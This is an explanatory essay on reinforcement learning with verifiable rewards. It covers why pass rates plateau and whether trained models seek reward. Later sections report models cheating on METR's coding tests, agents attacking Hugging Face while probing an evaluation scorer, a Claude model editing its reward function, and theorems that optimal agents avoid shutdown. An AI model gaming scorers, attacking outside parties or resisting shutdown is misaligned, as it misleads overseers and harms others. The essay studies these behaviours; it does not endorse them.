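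Regrading a sample of answers by hand at the plateau would show how much of the ceiling comes from verifier errors. If the checker behind the 64.5% figure wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers, about 21% of the answers it rejected would be correct, and a sample of 400 rejected answers would be enough to estimate that share to within about 4 percentage points. The sample should also include accepted answers, because false positives that the model has learned to exploit would appear only there.

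## Which policy outcome rewards lead to in theory

If the verifier makes no mistakes, a reward-optimal model solves every problem. A common argument says that enough training must produce such a model. It has four premises:

1. Only a reward-optimal policy maximises the training objective.
2. Gradient ascent, which repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that raises the objective fastest, reaches the maximum.
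3. The sampled answers supply the gradient.
4. What the model learns on its training problems carries over to other problems.

If all four held, any run that plateaued below 100% would have been stopped too early. Each holds only under certain conditions, and which one fails determines whether more compute would help. The calculations below assume a perfect verifier.

### Many policies earn the full reward

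A pass/fail reward doesn't distinguish between correct answers. A model that always writes the same correct proof earns the same reward as one that chooses among ten correct proofs. The objective depends only on the total probability of passing, so many policies are optimal, and the reward doesn't determine which of them training reaches.

Suppose a model has two methods that always work. It uses A 30% of the time and B 20% of the time, and fails otherwise. Theorists usually study a softmax policy, which gives each option a score $\theta$ and chooses it with probability proportional to $e^{\theta}$. If $p$ is the pass rate, gradient ascent raises the scores at the rates

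$$\frac{d\theta_A}{dt} = \pi_A(1-p), \qquad \frac{d\theta_B}{dt} = \pi_B(1-p)$$

A's score rises faster because the model already uses A more often. Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that $e^{-\theta_A} - e^{-\theta_B}$ stays constant throughout training, so A's score can grow without limit but B's cannot.

| Pass rate | B's share of the correct answers |
|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 40% |
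| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 17% |
| 99.99% | 2.5% |

B keeps getting rarer long after the pass rate looks flat, although the reward never favours A. Cheng and colleagues state the general result for their simplified model, in which training without a KL penalty collapses the policy onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. The model may therefore lose the ability to solve other problems that need B.

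### Where a KL penalty puts the optimum

With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, training no longer maximises reward alone. For one problem, with base model $\pi_0$, the objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The probabilities must sum to 1, so at the maximum the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ equals the same constant $\lambda$:

$$r(y) - \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + 1\right] = \lambda \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}}$$

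The penalty multiplies the probability of every correct answer by the same factor, $e^{1/\beta}$, before rescaling. Methods A and B would therefore keep their original proportions, however small the penalty. If the base model passes with probability $p_0$, the optimal pass rate $p^*$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

The left side is the log-odds of passing, and the penalty allows them to rise by exactly $1/\beta$.

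| Base pass rate | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.98% | 97.4% | 64.9% | 40.5% |
| 1% | 99.6% | 60.0% | 6.9% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 68.8% | 1.5% | 0.07% | 0.03% |

A longer run would not exceed these limits. A strong penalty reduces performance most on the problems that the base model rarely solves, where training has the most room to improve it.

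The KL penalty slows learning but no longer limits the final success rate if developers keep updating the reference model, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps for R1-Zero. Each update allows the log-odds to rise by another $1/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.5$, a problem that starts at 1% would reach 6.9% before the first update, then 36%, 80% and 97% before the next three, if each stage had time to reach its optimum. Khatri and colleagues used no KL penalty, so this limit cannot explain their 64.5% ceiling.

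GRPO complicates the calculation because it divides rewards by the standard deviation within each group. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed this case, leaving out clipping. The analysis treats training as a series of rounds, and in each round the model moves all the way to the optimum for rewards standardised with the previous round's pass rate. If $p_n$ is the pass rate after round $n$ and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, then

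$$\ln\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}}$$

The standard deviation of a pass/fail reward is at most 0.5, so with standardisation the log-odds of passing rise by at least about $2/\beta$, compared with about $1/\beta$ without it. Mroueh proves that if the pass rate settles over the rounds, it settles above its starting value. However, a pass rate that starts at exactly zero stays at zero.

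There can be more than one such resting point. For a problem that starts at a 1% pass rate with $\beta = 0.5$, the formula raises the pass rate to nearly 100% in the first round and keeps it there. A run that moved in small steps would stop at about 38%, because the standard deviation grows as the pass rate approaches 50%, which weakens the standardised reward until the penalty balances it. The formula can also make the pass rate swing back and forth. With $\beta = 5$ and a start of 0.1%, the pass rate goes to 35% in one round and back to about 0.15% in the next.

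Mroueh tested the theory by training a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters for one pass over GSM8K. With $\beta = 0.1$, its average pass rate on the 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The pass rate quickly reached 100% on some questions, oscillated on others, and hardly changed on those that started at zero. The average rose, as the theory predicts, but ended well below the predicted level. At this penalty, the formula predicts almost 100% for any question that the model initially answered correctly at least once in 50 attempts. Mroueh attributes the gap to computational and statistical errors. The run was also short, and the formula describes problems the model trains on, not test questions.

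### How fast gradient ascent climbs

Without a penalty, the simplest case has one problem and one parameter $\theta$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The slope of $p$ with respect to $\theta$ is $p(1-p)$. Gradient ascent moves $\theta$ at a rate equal to that slope, and $p$ then changes by the slope times the movement:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = p(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \big(p(1-p)\big)^2$$

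The rate $dp/dt$ is always positive, so $p$ approaches 100%. But when $p$ is small, the rate is about $p^2$, so a problem at 0.1% improves about 100 times more slowly than one at 1%. When $p$ is near 100%, the gap $u = 1-p$ follows $du/dt \approx -u^2$, which gives $u \approx 1/t$. Each doubling of training then halves the remaining gap.

Dividing the reward by its standard deviation, as GRPO does, changes the exponent from 2 to 3/2 if groups are very large. The table gives the time needed to reach 50% in both cases. The learning rate sets the unit of time, so only the growth down each column matters.

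| Starting pass rate | Plain gradient | Standardised reward, very large groups |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 5 |
| 1% | 108 | 20 |
| 0.1% | 1,013 | 63 |
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 200 |

The curves are symmetric, so going from 50% to 99% takes as long as going from 1% to 50%.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proved that the same pattern holds with any number of options. If the gradient is exact, the gap to the best possible reward after $t$ updates is at most $1/(c^2 t)$, where $c$ is the best option's lowest probability during training. The paper also proved that the gap eventually stays above $\Delta^2/(6t)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward between the best and second-best options. For a pass/fail reward $\Delta$ is 1, so with ordinary step sizes the gap can't shrink faster than $1/t$. The upper bound is loose. If the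 better of two options starts at 1% probability, the bound gives no information until update 10,000, but the paper's update rule, which changes both options' scores with a step size of 2/5, reaches 50% after about 135 updates.

Graded rewards can cause a much longer delay. Mei and colleagues simulated three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the policy started with probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, it was close to optimal after 100 updates. When it started with 1%, 5% and 94%, it took more than 7,000 updates to leave the second-best option. That option was more likely at first, so its probability grew faster. Once it dominated, the average reward was close to 0.9, and the best option's probability grew slowly because its reward was only slightly above average. A pass/fail reward avoids this delay on a single problem because it has no second-best score. The same effect might explain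 why training with partial credit stalled on the factory puzzles of Sun and colleagues until they switched to pass/fail, since a program that passes most of the tests is a good second-best option.

When the policy has to make a sequence of choices, convergence can take far longer. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a problem with a chain of states and at most three actions in each. The policy starts with equal probabilities and gets exact gradients, yet the number of updates needed to come within 0.07 of the best average value is at least

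$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|\mathcal{S}|^{\,2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $|\mathcal{S}|$ the number of states, $1/(1-\gamma)$ roughly the number of steps over which rewards matter, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. This happens because the policy can't improve an early choice until it has learned later ones. Along the chain, the time each state takes is roughly the time taken by the state two places before it, raised to the power 1.5. If one state took 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later would take about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion.

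Li and colleagues designed this chain as a worst case, so it doesn't predict how training will go for language models, which also start with far better than equal probabilities. The result does show that a proof of eventual convergence doesn't establish whether an affordable run will converge. A related method, the natural policy gradient, avoids the exponential delay by correcting each step for the current probabilities, so it doesn't learn rare options more slowly. PPO is based on this method, and GRPO is derived from PPO. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, traces the delay to moments when the best action's probability is close to zero. It describes an extra penalty that stops any probability from getting too small, which makes the required number of updates grow polynomially instead of exponentially.

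A bonus for varied output (entropy) also speeds up convergence. Mei and colleagues prove that training then converges exponentially fast, but to a different policy, which picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the option's reward and $\tau$ is the strength of the bonus. That policy could be very bad for a language model. With one correct answer among a million equally available strings and $\tau = 0.1$, it would be right about 2% of the time. A KL penalty does less harm because it pulls the model towards the base model instead of towards random text. Mei and colleagues suggest starting with the bonus and later turning it off, which removes the bias, although the first stage may need to be long.

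### When the samples contain no signal

The convergence theorems assume exact gradients, which would require averaging over every possible answer. In practice GRPO estimates the gradient from a small group of rollouts. If the model solves a problem with probability 0.001, the chance that a group of 16 contains at least one success is

$$1 - 0.999^{16} \approx 1.6\%$$

The other 98.4% of groups contain only failures, so the model learns nothing from them. If a run trains on the problem ten times, as a 16,000 GPU-hour run by Khatri and colleagues does, the chance of at least one success is only 15%, unless practice on other problems raises the success rate first.

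Small groups also remove most of the benefit of standardising rewards. In the one-parameter model, the update from a group equals the standard deviation of its rewards. For a success rate of 0.001, that standard deviation is 0.032 in a very large group but averages 0.0039 in groups of 16, about an eighth as much. Climbing from a low success rate $p$ therefore takes time proportional to $1/p$, as with the plain gradient. Near a success rate of 1, nearly all groups contain only successes and so give no update, and the remaining gap shrinks like $1/t$, compared with $1/t^2$ for very large groups.

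Sampling can also make a run settle permanently on an inferior method. Suppose method A passes half the time and method B always passes, but the model uses B only 1% of the time. The natural policy gradient raises each method's score in proportion to its reward, so on average it favours B. With single rollouts, however, the algorithm can update only the method it has just tried, and it divides the step by that method's probability to keep the average correct. Until the model tries B, only A's score rises, which makes B even less likely to be tried.

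With a step size that multiplies A's odds by about 1.1 after each success, B becomes rare so quickly that the model has about an 80% chance of never trying it again. Runs that never do level off at a pass rate of 50%. Most of the others try B early, switch to it and reach nearly 100%. With a step size one-tenth as large, the chance of never trying B again falls to about 13%. So the method that converges fastest with exact gradients can commit to the worse option too early when it relies on samples.

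GRPO offers some protection because it subtracts the group's average reward. If all 16 rollouts use A, the positive and negative advantages add up to zero, so the probability of choosing B stays at 1%. B then appears in about 15% of groups, so the model can still learn that B is better. The theory is less complete for noisy gradients than for exact ones. Mei and colleagues point out that starting with equal probabilities is not enough in the noisy case, which they leave for later work. Li and colleagues cite evidence that a softmax policy with a poor start can get stuck on an inferior option even in a problem with a single state.

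### From training problems to new ones

The theorems also don't cover problems outside the training set. Mei and colleagues assume that training starts from every state with some probability. They show that if it never starts from a particular state, the gradient for that state can be zero, which leaves the policy there unchanged. In a model with separate scores for each problem, this would apply to every held-out problem. Any improvement on new problems comes from parameters shared with the training problems.

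In Cheng and colleagues' simplified model with a single training problem, the log-odds of choosing a valid strategy on a new problem rise $c$ times as much as on the training problem, where $c$ is the similarity of the two problems. The table applies this formula to two problems that both start with a 1% chance of a valid strategy, with $\beta = 0.1$.

| Similarity to the training problem | Limit on the new problem |
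|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% |
| 0.2 | 6.9% |
| 0 | 1% |

In every row, the model is nearly perfect on the training problem, but its performance on the new problem levels off anywhere from 1% to 99.6%. Without a penalty, the gap on the new problem shrinks like $1/t^c$ if both problems have the same valid strategies, so at $c = 0.5$ a hundredfold increase in training reduces the gap only tenfold.

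Khatri and colleagues fitted their asymptote to scores on held-out problems. A policy that solved every training problem every time would maximize its training reward, but could still level off at 64.5% on held-out problems. A plateau in the validation score therefore doesn't show that the training reward has stopped rising. Testing whether it has requires fresh samples on all the training problems at the end of a run. The pass rate within training batches is unsuitable because ScaleRL removes problems the model has mastered.

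### Slow climbs and limits

The 100,000 GPU-hour run can help test these explanations. If every held-out problem were on a slow $1/t$ approach to 100%, doubling the compute from 50,000 hours would have cut the fitted curve's gap to 100% from 37.9 points to about 19, but the gap fell only to 36.3. The plateau must therefore come from a subset of problems that were barely improving, either because the model almost never solved similar problems in training or because nothing it learned in training carried over to them.

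The average score can't distinguish slow learning from a real limit. If training on one problem alone took 10,000 GPU-hours to raise its success rate from 1% to 50%, a problem that starts at 0.01% would take nearly a million to reach 50% in the same way. In a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, the second problem would appear to have reached a limit.

| Cause of the plateau | Slow climb or limit | What would change it |
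|---|---|---|
| The model already solves the problem almost every time | Slow climb, with the gap halving at each doubling | More training |
| Success is rare but possible | Slow climb, with time proportional to $1/p$ | More attempts, or easier related problems |
| A second-best answer earns partial credit | Slow climb, with a long flat stretch | A switch to pass/fail reward |
| The model never produces a correct answer | Limit | Partial credit or worked examples |
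| KL penalty with a fixed reference model | Limit | A weaker penalty or an updated reference |
| Early commitment to an inferior method | Limit for that run | Smaller steps or larger groups |
| New problems need something the training problems don't teach | Limit | Different training problems |

The slow climbs reach the reward-optimal score if training continues long enough, but some would need far more compute than anyone could supply. More compute with the same recipe and data would not change the limits. Repeating a run with a different random seed would help detect early commitment, because runs that commit to different methods level off at different scores. The three repeat runs by Khatri and colleagues had similar asymptotes, so there is no sign that chance commitments had a large effect on the average.

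## Whether trained models come close to reward-optimal behaviour

The claim that training has made a model "reward-optimal" can mean any of three things. It can mean that the model is a high scorer, earning nearly as much reward on its training problems as any model could. It can mean that the model exploits the reward, doing whatever earns reward even where the designers wanted something else. Or it can mean that the model seeks reward and treats the tasks only as a way to get it.

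None of these claims implies the others. A model that has learned arithmetic perfectly scores 100% on sums without using shortcuts or seeking reward, while a model that seeks reward but can't do the sums scores badly. Egashira and colleagues' models learned to exploit a faulty verifier by writing "python", but a model can learn to write one word without having any aim.

A model's score depends largely on how hard the problems are. Cursor's Composer 2.5 learned to solve most of its training problems, while the model that Yue and colleagues trained on competition mathematics still failed more than half of its training problems.

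### Turner's argument against inferring a goal

Many AI safety researchers used to assume that a capable enough system trained by reinforcement learning would pursue reward. The alignment researcher Alex Turner disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), which defines a "reward optimizer" as a system that reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both.

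Turner's starting point is that the training program uses reward to adjust the model's parameters, and the model never receives the reward value itself. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to remove the suggestion of pleasure. In his example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the network was using to recognise and pick up rubbish. If the robot later works out what the button does, its training has given it no reason to press the button itself.

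Turner argues that selecting for high reward in training need not produce systems that want high reward, just as evolution selected for genetic fitness and produced people who mostly pursue other things. He also points out that selection for reward is equally selection for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. You can't tell from rewards alone which of these the agent has learned to pursue.

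Similarly, he rejects the appeal to convergence theorems because real learners don't try every action, so the theorems' guarantee doesn't cover them. A person whose learning algorithm was certain to find the best policy would travel across the world to take a very rewarding drug.

Turner limits his argument to policy-gradient methods without a learned model of the environment, such as PPO and GRPO. He thinks agents may come to value reward as a weaker, secondary motive. He had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model.

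### Replies

Critics mostly agreed that reward-seeking does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but they disagreed about how likely it is. One reply is that no verifier matches the designers' intentions exactly, so a system that understands its situation will earn more by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Training should then favour reward-seeking over time.

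Suppose honest attempts pass 80% of the time, and on 5% of problems a shortcut always gets past the checker. A model that takes every available shortcut passes 81% of the time, only one point more. On the affected problems, though, the gain is 20 points, so training will reinforce the shortcut if the model ever tries it. This pushes the model towards exploiting the reward. It pushes the model towards seeking reward only if a general habit of working out what the checker accepts finds more shortcuts than separately learned tricks do. That seems more plausible for a capable model facing many different checkers than for a small one facing a single flaw.

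Turner's robot starts with no idea of reward, so training has no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But pretraining exposes a language model to a great deal of text about reinforcement learning before its first rollout, and some of its reasoning may already concern what will score well. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

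Part of the dispute is about what "goal" means. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) distinguishes target states, which an agent tries to bring about, from success metrics, which a learning process uses to judge the agent. Reward is a success metric during training. After training, the model's choices depend only on what it has learned, so reward plays a role only if it has become a target.

Turner's argument shows that a high training score doesn't imply that a model seeks reward, but it doesn't show that reward-seeking models are rare. Two models with different aims can behave identically on every training problem, so telling them apart requires observing them in situations where their aims conflict.

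### Exploitation in frontier models

The clearest recent evidence comes from a test of GPT-5.6 Sol in which the model's shortcuts made the result unreliable. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship of a family of three models previewed in June 2026. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, tried to estimate Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. The test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

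METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits flaws in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Sol's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
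| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The interval in the middle row is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. According to Transformer, the lowest figure puts Sol level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

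If reward means whatever the scorer accepts, the bottom row is the closest measure of how well Sol earns reward, and the top row is the closest measure of its engineering ability. The gap between them is strong evidence that Sol exploits the scorer, but it doesn't show why. METR tested the finished model and did not observe its training rewards, so it can't tell how far reinforcement learning produced the behaviour. It also believes that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

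An incident in July 2026 offers some evidence about agents' aims. During a cybersecurity evaluation, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. An AI classifier identified this as the main motive for about 60 of 100 agents, and finding task solutions or other agents' records as the main motive for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

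An agent that studies the scorer is trying to pass, which is closer to seeking reward than learning one trick is. But many of the tasks these agents faced were impossible to complete as intended, which makes any other way of passing more attractive. Some agents also took serious risks with their own task to help others. A model that cared only about its own reward wouldn't do that unless it had already given up on passing.

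In published studies of training, models show the same pattern of exploitation without clearly pursuing reward itself. Discussing a 2025 OpenAI study of reward hacking, Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, agreed that the model was optimising for something, but thought its goal was to pass the tests. He noted that examples of the model's reasoning did not mention reward. After Anthropic trained a Claude model on a series of increasingly serious forms of gaming, the model altered its own reward function in far fewer than 1% of trials.

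These results favour exploitation as the description of current models, but not decisively. A reward-seeking model has little reason to edit the reward function if it expects to fail or can earn the reward more easily another way. Written reasoning is also ambiguous, because "this will get a higher reward" may just mean "this will do well". METR adds that it might become more worried if later models showed fewer undesirable tendencies, since they could have learned to hide them.

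### Theorems about optimal agents

Some of the best-known theoretical arguments about advanced AI assume agents that are optimal for their reward. Whether these arguments apply to trained models depends on how close to optimal an agent must be for them to hold.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proves that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Suppose an agent can accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If the rewards for all four outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so an optimal agent stays on for three-quarters of reward functions.

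This picture assumes that the agent can see everything it could do. Turner told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it involves an AI that considers a range of outcomes, applies a rule to them and works out which is best. A language model trained on samples has not compared all its options in this way. In the example, if training never samples two of the three outcomes available to an agent that stays on, the choice is between one outcome of staying on and one of shutting down. The agent then stays on for only half the reward functions, so it no longer tends to stay on.

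In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli showed that the agent need not be optimal, only retargetable, which roughly means that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect its choices from one set of outcomes to a larger one. Suppose an agent in the example often errs, but chooses outcomes with higher reward more often and otherwise treats the four outcomes alike. Averaged over the reward functions, it must choose each outcome a quarter of the time, so it still stays on three-quarters of the time. The result depends on behaviour changing to match the reward, and a training process that can't reach some outcomes may fail that condition however long it runs. The result also concerns most possible reward functions, whereas developers choose theirs deliberately.

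### A theorem that allows for failure

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) show in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently capable agent responds to different goals can work out how the agent's environment behaves. Their result includes an explicit tolerance for error.

Their environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, doesn't change over time. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.

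An agent $\pi$ has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ up to depth $n$ if, for every goal $\psi$ of depth at most $n$ and every possible starting state $s_0$,

$$P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi, s_0) \;\ge\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \text{ achieved} \mid \pi', s_0)$$

The maximum is the best chance that any policy has of achieving that goal. For $n > 1$, the theorem says that the agent's policy determines an estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of each transition probability with an error of at most

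$$\left|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

When $\delta$ is small and $n$ is large, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to $\delta/\sqrt{n}$ plus a term of order $1/n$.

The proof gives the agent either-or goals and observes which option it pursues. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability. One could ask the agent to commit to the door opening either more than 30 times in 50 presses or at most 30 times, then repeat the question with 31, 32 and so on. A perfect agent switches sides near the typical number of openings, which reveals the probability. An agent with a failure rate of 10% may pick the worse side when the two are nearly equally likely, which makes the switching point less precise.

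If the door opens 80% of the time, and the agent handles goals of depth 51 with a failure rate of at most 10%, the bound is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{50 \times 0.9}} \approx 0.084$$

The estimate can be wrong by at most 8.4 percentage points. The table gives the same bound for other agents.

| Depth of goals | $\delta = 0$ | $\delta = 0.1$ | $\delta = 0.5$ | $\delta = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
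| 2 | 57 points | 60 points | no information | no information |
| 11 | 18 | 19 | 25 | 57 |
| 51 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 11 | 25 |
| 501 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 8.0 |

Greater depth can compensate for unreliability: an agent that achieves goals of depth 501 at only a tenth of the best possible rate reveals as much about the transition probabilities as a perfect agent limited to depth 51. The probabilities of rare events are harder to estimate. For an event with a probability of 0.1%, an agent with depth 51 and a 10% failure rate gives an error bound of about 0.7 percentage points, more than six times the probability itself. Agents may therefore satisfy the theorem without knowing about rare events. Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes reveal nothing about the transition probabilities.

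Later work has begun to treat the conclusion as settled. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate environments, cites the theorem as establishing that general-purpose agents must have world models. The theorem shows only that an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the transition probabilities, whether or not the agent uses anything like an explicit simulation. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses two of the assumptions that fit language models least well, that the agent sees everything and that it never varies its choices.

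### Why a pass rate is not a failure rate

Khatri and colleagues fitted a ceiling of 0.645 to their longest run, but this ceiling doesn't determine $\delta$, because an average pass rate doesn't determine the failure rate. Setting $\delta$ to $1 - 0.645 = 0.355$ would give an error bound of 10 points for the door, at depth 51, but that bound would have no basis. All three of these hypothetical agents have an average success rate of 64.5%.

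| Agent's success rate | Best possible success rate | $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 64.5% on every goal | 100% on every goal | 0.355 |
| 100% on 64.5% of goals, 0% on the others | 100% on every goal | 1 |
| 64.5% on every goal | 64.5% on every goal | 0 |

The definition of $\delta$ covers every goal up to the stated depth, so one achievable goal that the agent always fails raises $\delta$ to 1. The bound then has zero in the denominator and gives no information. This matters for reasoning models because their average pass rates often combine problems they nearly always solve with others they never solve. The definition also compares the agent with the best achievable result, whereas a pass rate compares it with a perfect score. If the best policy achieves a goal half the time, an agent that achieves it 45% of the time has a failure rate of 10% on that goal.

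Mathematics problems are also not the right kind of goal. If the environment is the text the model is writing, each new token is added to the end, and the text never returns to an earlier state. This violates the assumption that the agent can reach any state from any other. The transitions are also deterministic, so even if the theorem applied, it would show only that the model's choices reflect how writing a token changes the text, and not how well the model understands mathematics.

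The proof uses only $n$ particular goals, so the rate does not have to hold for every goal. In experiments, Richens and colleagues also used an average failure rate, capped at 4%, and the recovered model became more accurate as the agent mastered deeper goals. An average can therefore be useful in practice, but only if it averages failure rates relative to the best possible result, over a defined set of goals in one environment.

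### Measurements that would make the theorems apply

A coding agent in a fixed sandbox is a better candidate than a model answering mathematics questions. Researchers would first need to describe the sandbox's states and list the goals. Each goal would have to be a state of the sandbox, such as a repaired program, rather than a scorer's verdict. METR's results for Sol show how much the choice between the two could change the measured success rate.

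They would then need a success rate for each goal. Where the best possible rate is 100%, a model that succeeds in 29 out of 29 attempts has, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below 10% on that goal. Showing this for 50 goals at once takes about 66 attempts at each, or 3,300 in all, with no failures. Even a model that fails only one attempt in a thousand would probably fail at least once, so a realistic test would allow some failures and use more attempts.

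The best achievable rate is harder to find. For Hex, it is known from perfect play on small boards. For open-ended work, researchers can only use the best result anyone has achieved, which makes the model look closer to optimal than it is. If a model succeeds 54% of the time and the best known system succeeds 60% of the time, the model appears to fall 10% short of the best rate, but it actually falls 40% short if the true maximum is 90%.

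The important measurement for the power-seeking results is how behaviour changes with the reward. Researchers could train copies of one model with the rewards for different outcomes swapped, then check whether each copy's choices follow the swap. A single trained model can't provide this evidence, even if it scores highly.

A test for reward-seeking must make the model choose between completing a task and getting credit for it, in situations where training has not already taught it which to choose. Under Turner's proposed standard, a reward-seeking model would reliably choose the credit in a wide range of settings without being told to maximise reward, and would try to influence the reward signal itself. The model must also not recognise that it is being tested, and METR observed that Sol often reasoned about being in an evaluation.
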